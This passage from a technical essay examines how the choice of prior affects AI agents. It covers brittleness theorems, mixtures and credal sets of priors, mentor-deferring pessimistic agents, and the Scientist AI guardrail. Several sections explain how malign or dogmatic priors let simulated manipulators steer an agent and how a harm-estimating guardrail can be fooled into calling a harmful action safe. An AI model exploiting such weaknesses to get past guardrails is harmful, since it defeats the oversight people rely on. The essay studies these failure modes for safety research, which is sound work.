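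The same thing can happen with the stream of zeros. If we change machine A's prior by swapping its forecasts for step 1,001, but only for streams that begin with 1,000 zeros, the forecast after 1,000 zeros reverses. Yet the total variation distance between the two priors is only about one in a million, because such streams have a prior probability of about 2^(−20). In general, a change of size α can move a posterior probability by at most 2α/p, where p is the prior probability of the data. A small enough α is harmless when the set of possible outcomes is finite, but as measurements become ever more precise, p tends to zero and no fixed α is small enough.

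A second theorem applies when developers specify some features of the prior and leave the others open. Suppose they fix the distribution of the first k moments of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 (its mean, its mean square and so on). Before any data, the estimated mean is 0.5. After one sufficiently precise reading, some prior that fits the specification gives an estimate above 0.9. The published formula guarantees this when the reading is precise to about one in a million if k is 1, or about 2.5 × 10^(−15) if k is 3. At any fixed precision, then, the formula no longer guarantees such a shift once developers specify enough moments.

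Someone has to see the data before making the cut in the right place, which can make these priors seem contrived. Owhadi and colleagues argue in response that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data. They also use a calculation to answer the complaint that such priors make the observed data absurdly improbable. It requires every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor of α of some reference value, where α is at least 1. In their example, the highest posterior estimate is 0.5 for α = 1, 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. With α = 1 the answer is perfectly robust, but only because the data are equally probable under every hypothesis, so the agent learns nothing. If the limit applies to each reading separately, even a factor of 1.1 lets the highest estimate reach 0.99 after 24 readings.

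*Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the effect does not seem to be mainly due to Bayesian methods. One possible remedy is to deliberately use coarser data or models, though *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) calls it an open question whether coarsening works in general. Owhadi and colleagues also suggest checking a model with non-Bayesian methods, such as comparing artificial data generated from the model with the real data.

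For a developer, the main lesson is how to measure closeness between priors. Total variation distance limits the *difference* between the probabilities two priors assign to the data, which barely constrains the posterior once the data are very improbable, as any long history is. Translation costs limit the *ratio* of those probabilities, so they still constrain the posterior after any amount of data. The brittleness theorems therefore don't apply to a set of machines within fixed translation costs of each other, but such a set can still contain both A and B.

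### Mixing several priors

The easiest way to reduce dependence on one prior is to average several. By the usual regret bound, the total log loss of an even mixture of n priors is at most log₂ n bits more than that of the best prior in it, which is 1 bit for a mixture of two. The developer still has to choose the priors and their weights, and the agent has to compute every prior in the mixture.

A mixture can also weaken a dogmatic prior, which keeps an agent on one policy by making it expect "hell" if it deviates. In the earlier bandit, arm A yields 0.30, and trying arm B is worth 0.55 under the ordinary mixture but only 0.05 under the dogmatic prior. If an agent gives the dogmatic prior a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.9, it assigns hell a probability of 0.09. Trying B is then worth 0.50, so the agent tries it and learns that it doesn't lead to hell. With equal weights,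 trying B is worth exactly 0.30, the same as staying with A. The 1-bit guarantee doesn't explain this result, because it covers predictions, not rewards.

Mixing reference machines does much less against manipulators. In the invented comparison of description lengths, one machine favoured the manipulators' hypothesis over real physics by 30 bits, and another favoured real physics by 20. An even mixture of the two still favours the manipulators' hypothesis by 29 bits. The mixture averages probabilities, not their logarithms, so a hypothesis needs a short description on only one machine to get a substantial prior probability. Adding more machines as a precaution gives manipulators more chances to find one that favours their hypothesis.

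### Acting on the worst case over a set of priors

An agent can also keep its priors separate instead of averaging them. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions (convex means it includes all mixtures of its members). The agent calculates the expected result of each action under every distribution in the set and chooses the action whose worst expected result is best.

Vanessa Kosoy motivates this rule with a puzzle about urns in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). People tend to prefer betting on an urn they know is half red over one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they bet on. An agent with a single prior that treats the colours alike gives red a probability of one half in both cases, so it has no reason for this preference. If the agent instead allows any probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7 for the unknown urn, a ticket that pays 100 if red is drawn is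 worth 30 to it for that urn and 50 for the known one. An agent with both A's and B's priors in its set would pay almost nothing for a ticket on either outcome at step 1,001, while an agent with an even mixture of the two priors would pay 50 for either ticket.

Infra-Bayesianism builds on this idea. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), each member of the agent's set combines a probabilistic part with an added constant, called an offset. The offset can include the value of situations the data have ruled out, so the agent's choices after an update still fit the plan it made beforehand.

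Hypotheses in these theories can be incomplete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes hypotheses that specify one action for each situation, set a lower limit on how well that action does on average, and make no prediction about the other actions. The agent can therefore learn something true about its surroundings without having an exact description of them among its hypotheses. The guarantees are correspondingly modest. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the learner must identify the true credal set, and its reward is compared with the worst-case value of that set, which is an easier target than the best choice in hindsight.

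The worst-case rule handles a dogmatic prior badly:

| Agent's prior or priors | Value of keeping A | Value of trying B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 0.30 | 0.55 | B |
| Nine parts ordinary, one part dogmatic | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |
| Even mixture of the two | 0.30 | 0.30 | Either |
| Worst case over a set containing both | 0.30 | 0.05 | A |

A single dogmatic prior in the set determines the choice, no matter how many ordinary priors accompany it. Manipulators can't tempt the agent with a false promise as long as one prior in the set predicts a bad outcome, but they can scare it away from an action with a false threat. The developer also has to keep the set small. Universal priors can disagree about any forecast, so if the set included all of them, at least one would predict disaster for each action, and the agent would have no basis for choosing.

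### Asking a human when hypotheses disagree

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine the worst-case rule with a human mentor. Their agent has one prior, but at each step it:

1. ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total;
2. finds the policy with the best worst-case value among those models;
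3. draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world;
4. lets the mentor act if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

If the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. If an event has never happened, and a program within set limits of time and memory could recognise it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, even if the developer never thought to forbid it.

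The proof uses the same device as the dogmatic prior. For any event E, the agent's hypotheses include a world that matches the true one until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. While that world stays among the top models, the worst-case value of causing E is zero. If the world's prior weight is w, the agent respects the precedent with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. If the world takes 40 bits to describe, the top models must cover all but about one part in 10^14 of the posterior to give 99% confidence. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a while first can raise the weights, but they offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

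The agent therefore treats anything new as dangerous and relies on the mentor to show what is safe. Like the earlier agent Mentee, it may never try arm B if the mentor doesn't.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply similar caution to an agent that only imitates a human demonstrator. The agent has no reward to lose, so a threat of hell does not affect its actions. It keeps every model of the demonstrator whose posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one model assigns two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability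 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

How well the agent resembles the demonstrator depends on the true model staying among the leading ones. If that model has prior weight w, it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For a model that takes 20 bits to describe, 99% confidence requires an α of about 10^(−8). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the agent asks less and less often, and that an event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remains unlikely when the agent acts. But their limit on asking is extremely loose. With these figures and two possible actions, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking could be as high as 6 × 10^31.

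In practice the agent may ask far less. In a toy example, it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the demonstrator and an α of 10^(−14). Over twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

This design protects against manipulators who behave well until a critical moment. When they depart from what the demonstrator would do, the true model's predictions differ from theirs, so the agent is likely to ask the demonstrator, and the answer counts against the manipulators. But if the true model is 30 bits behind, as real physics was in the earlier comparison, the agent will consider it only if α is below about one in a billion. A smaller α also admits more false models, so the agent asks more questions.

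The developer must therefore estimate the prior weight of a truth she doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on this. They also acknowledge that no clear standard exists for choosing the language used to measure program length, so their method doesn't solve the problem of the priors.

### The Scientist AI programme

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals. One part generates causal theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they seem too likely to cause harm.

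The 2025 paper uses a Solomonoff-style prior, with the length of each theory measured "in some chosen language". It calls the choice of language an important question but leaves it open, along with whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough between theories. Its main argument for averaging is that a system which commits to one of several equally good theories may be confidently wrong about harm. Averaging gives the same protection as a mixture, with the same limits. Finding the theories is also difficult, since a network trained to generate them may miss good ones. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes supplying every theory that human scientists have already put forward.

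Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal safety argument. The training data record most claims as acts of communication, such as "this author wrote X", and leave the truth of X for the system to infer. Training pushes the system towards the exact posterior and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A system counts as dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of some harmful event above a set threshold. The main theorem is

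probability that training produces a dangerous system ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous systems among those with about the same training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small, because nothing in training selects for harm.

The argument assumes a good deal about the prior:

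- It gives positive probability to every causal model in the class, and at least one of those models is correct.
- It is "broad and epistemically neutral", for example by favouring short descriptions.
- Nobody has engineered it, or the data, to steer the posterior towards harm.
- The exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, is itself safe enough.

The theorem measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities, so it protects against a system that departs from the posterior but not against an incorrect posterior. The paper acknowledges that its theorems don't establish whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards. It also proves that the posterior treats futures alike if the prior doesn't distinguish between them. But that proof holds for any prior, including B's, so it can't show that the prior is neutral.

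On malign priors, Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If such a model dominated, people could find it by questioning the system about its explanations. The model would also raise the estimated risk of harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply is good when the model predicts that the agents will do visible damage, but weaker against simulators who want the user to think that a harmful action is safe, because their hypothesis then predicts no harm. They also expect harmful mechanisms to occupy a small part of the space of models, since most models don't encode the coordination such mechanisms need. In Christiano's argument, however, no one has to encode the manipulators, because they evolve inside a universe with a short description.

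The design may still help because its hypotheses are about statements rather than a stream of sensor readings. Kosoy blamed the malign prior problem partly on agents that look for the shortest explanation of their own observations. But the design's models also have to account for which statements end up in its data, so it may not escape the problem completely.

Consistency checks don't test a system's prior. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes one that compares a direct answer with an average over possible explanations. If the two differ, the answer depends on how someone splits up the question. The check can expose a poor approximation, but exact agents on machines A and B would both pass.

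The guardrail can also use a more cautious rule than averaging. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. They then select the theory with the largest product and use its probability of harm as the estimate. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.99 and predicts harm with probability 0.001, while another has a posterior of 0.01 and predicts harm with probability 0.5. The products are 0.00099 and 0.005, so the cautious estimate is 0.5, while the posterior-weighted average is about 0.006.

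If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, and the true theory has a positive prior, this estimate eventually stays at or above the true probability of harm. Before that point it can be far too low. Suppose the true theory predicts certain harm but has a posterior of only one in a million. The product of its posterior and its predicted probability of harm is 0.000001. A favoured theory that predicts harm with probability 0.001 has a much larger product, so the guardrail reports a risk of 0.001 for an action that is certain to do harm. The rule can also be too strict. With the dogmatic prior it would put the risk of pulling arm B at 100%, and a guardrail that blocked the pull would keep the agent from seeing evidence that B is safe.
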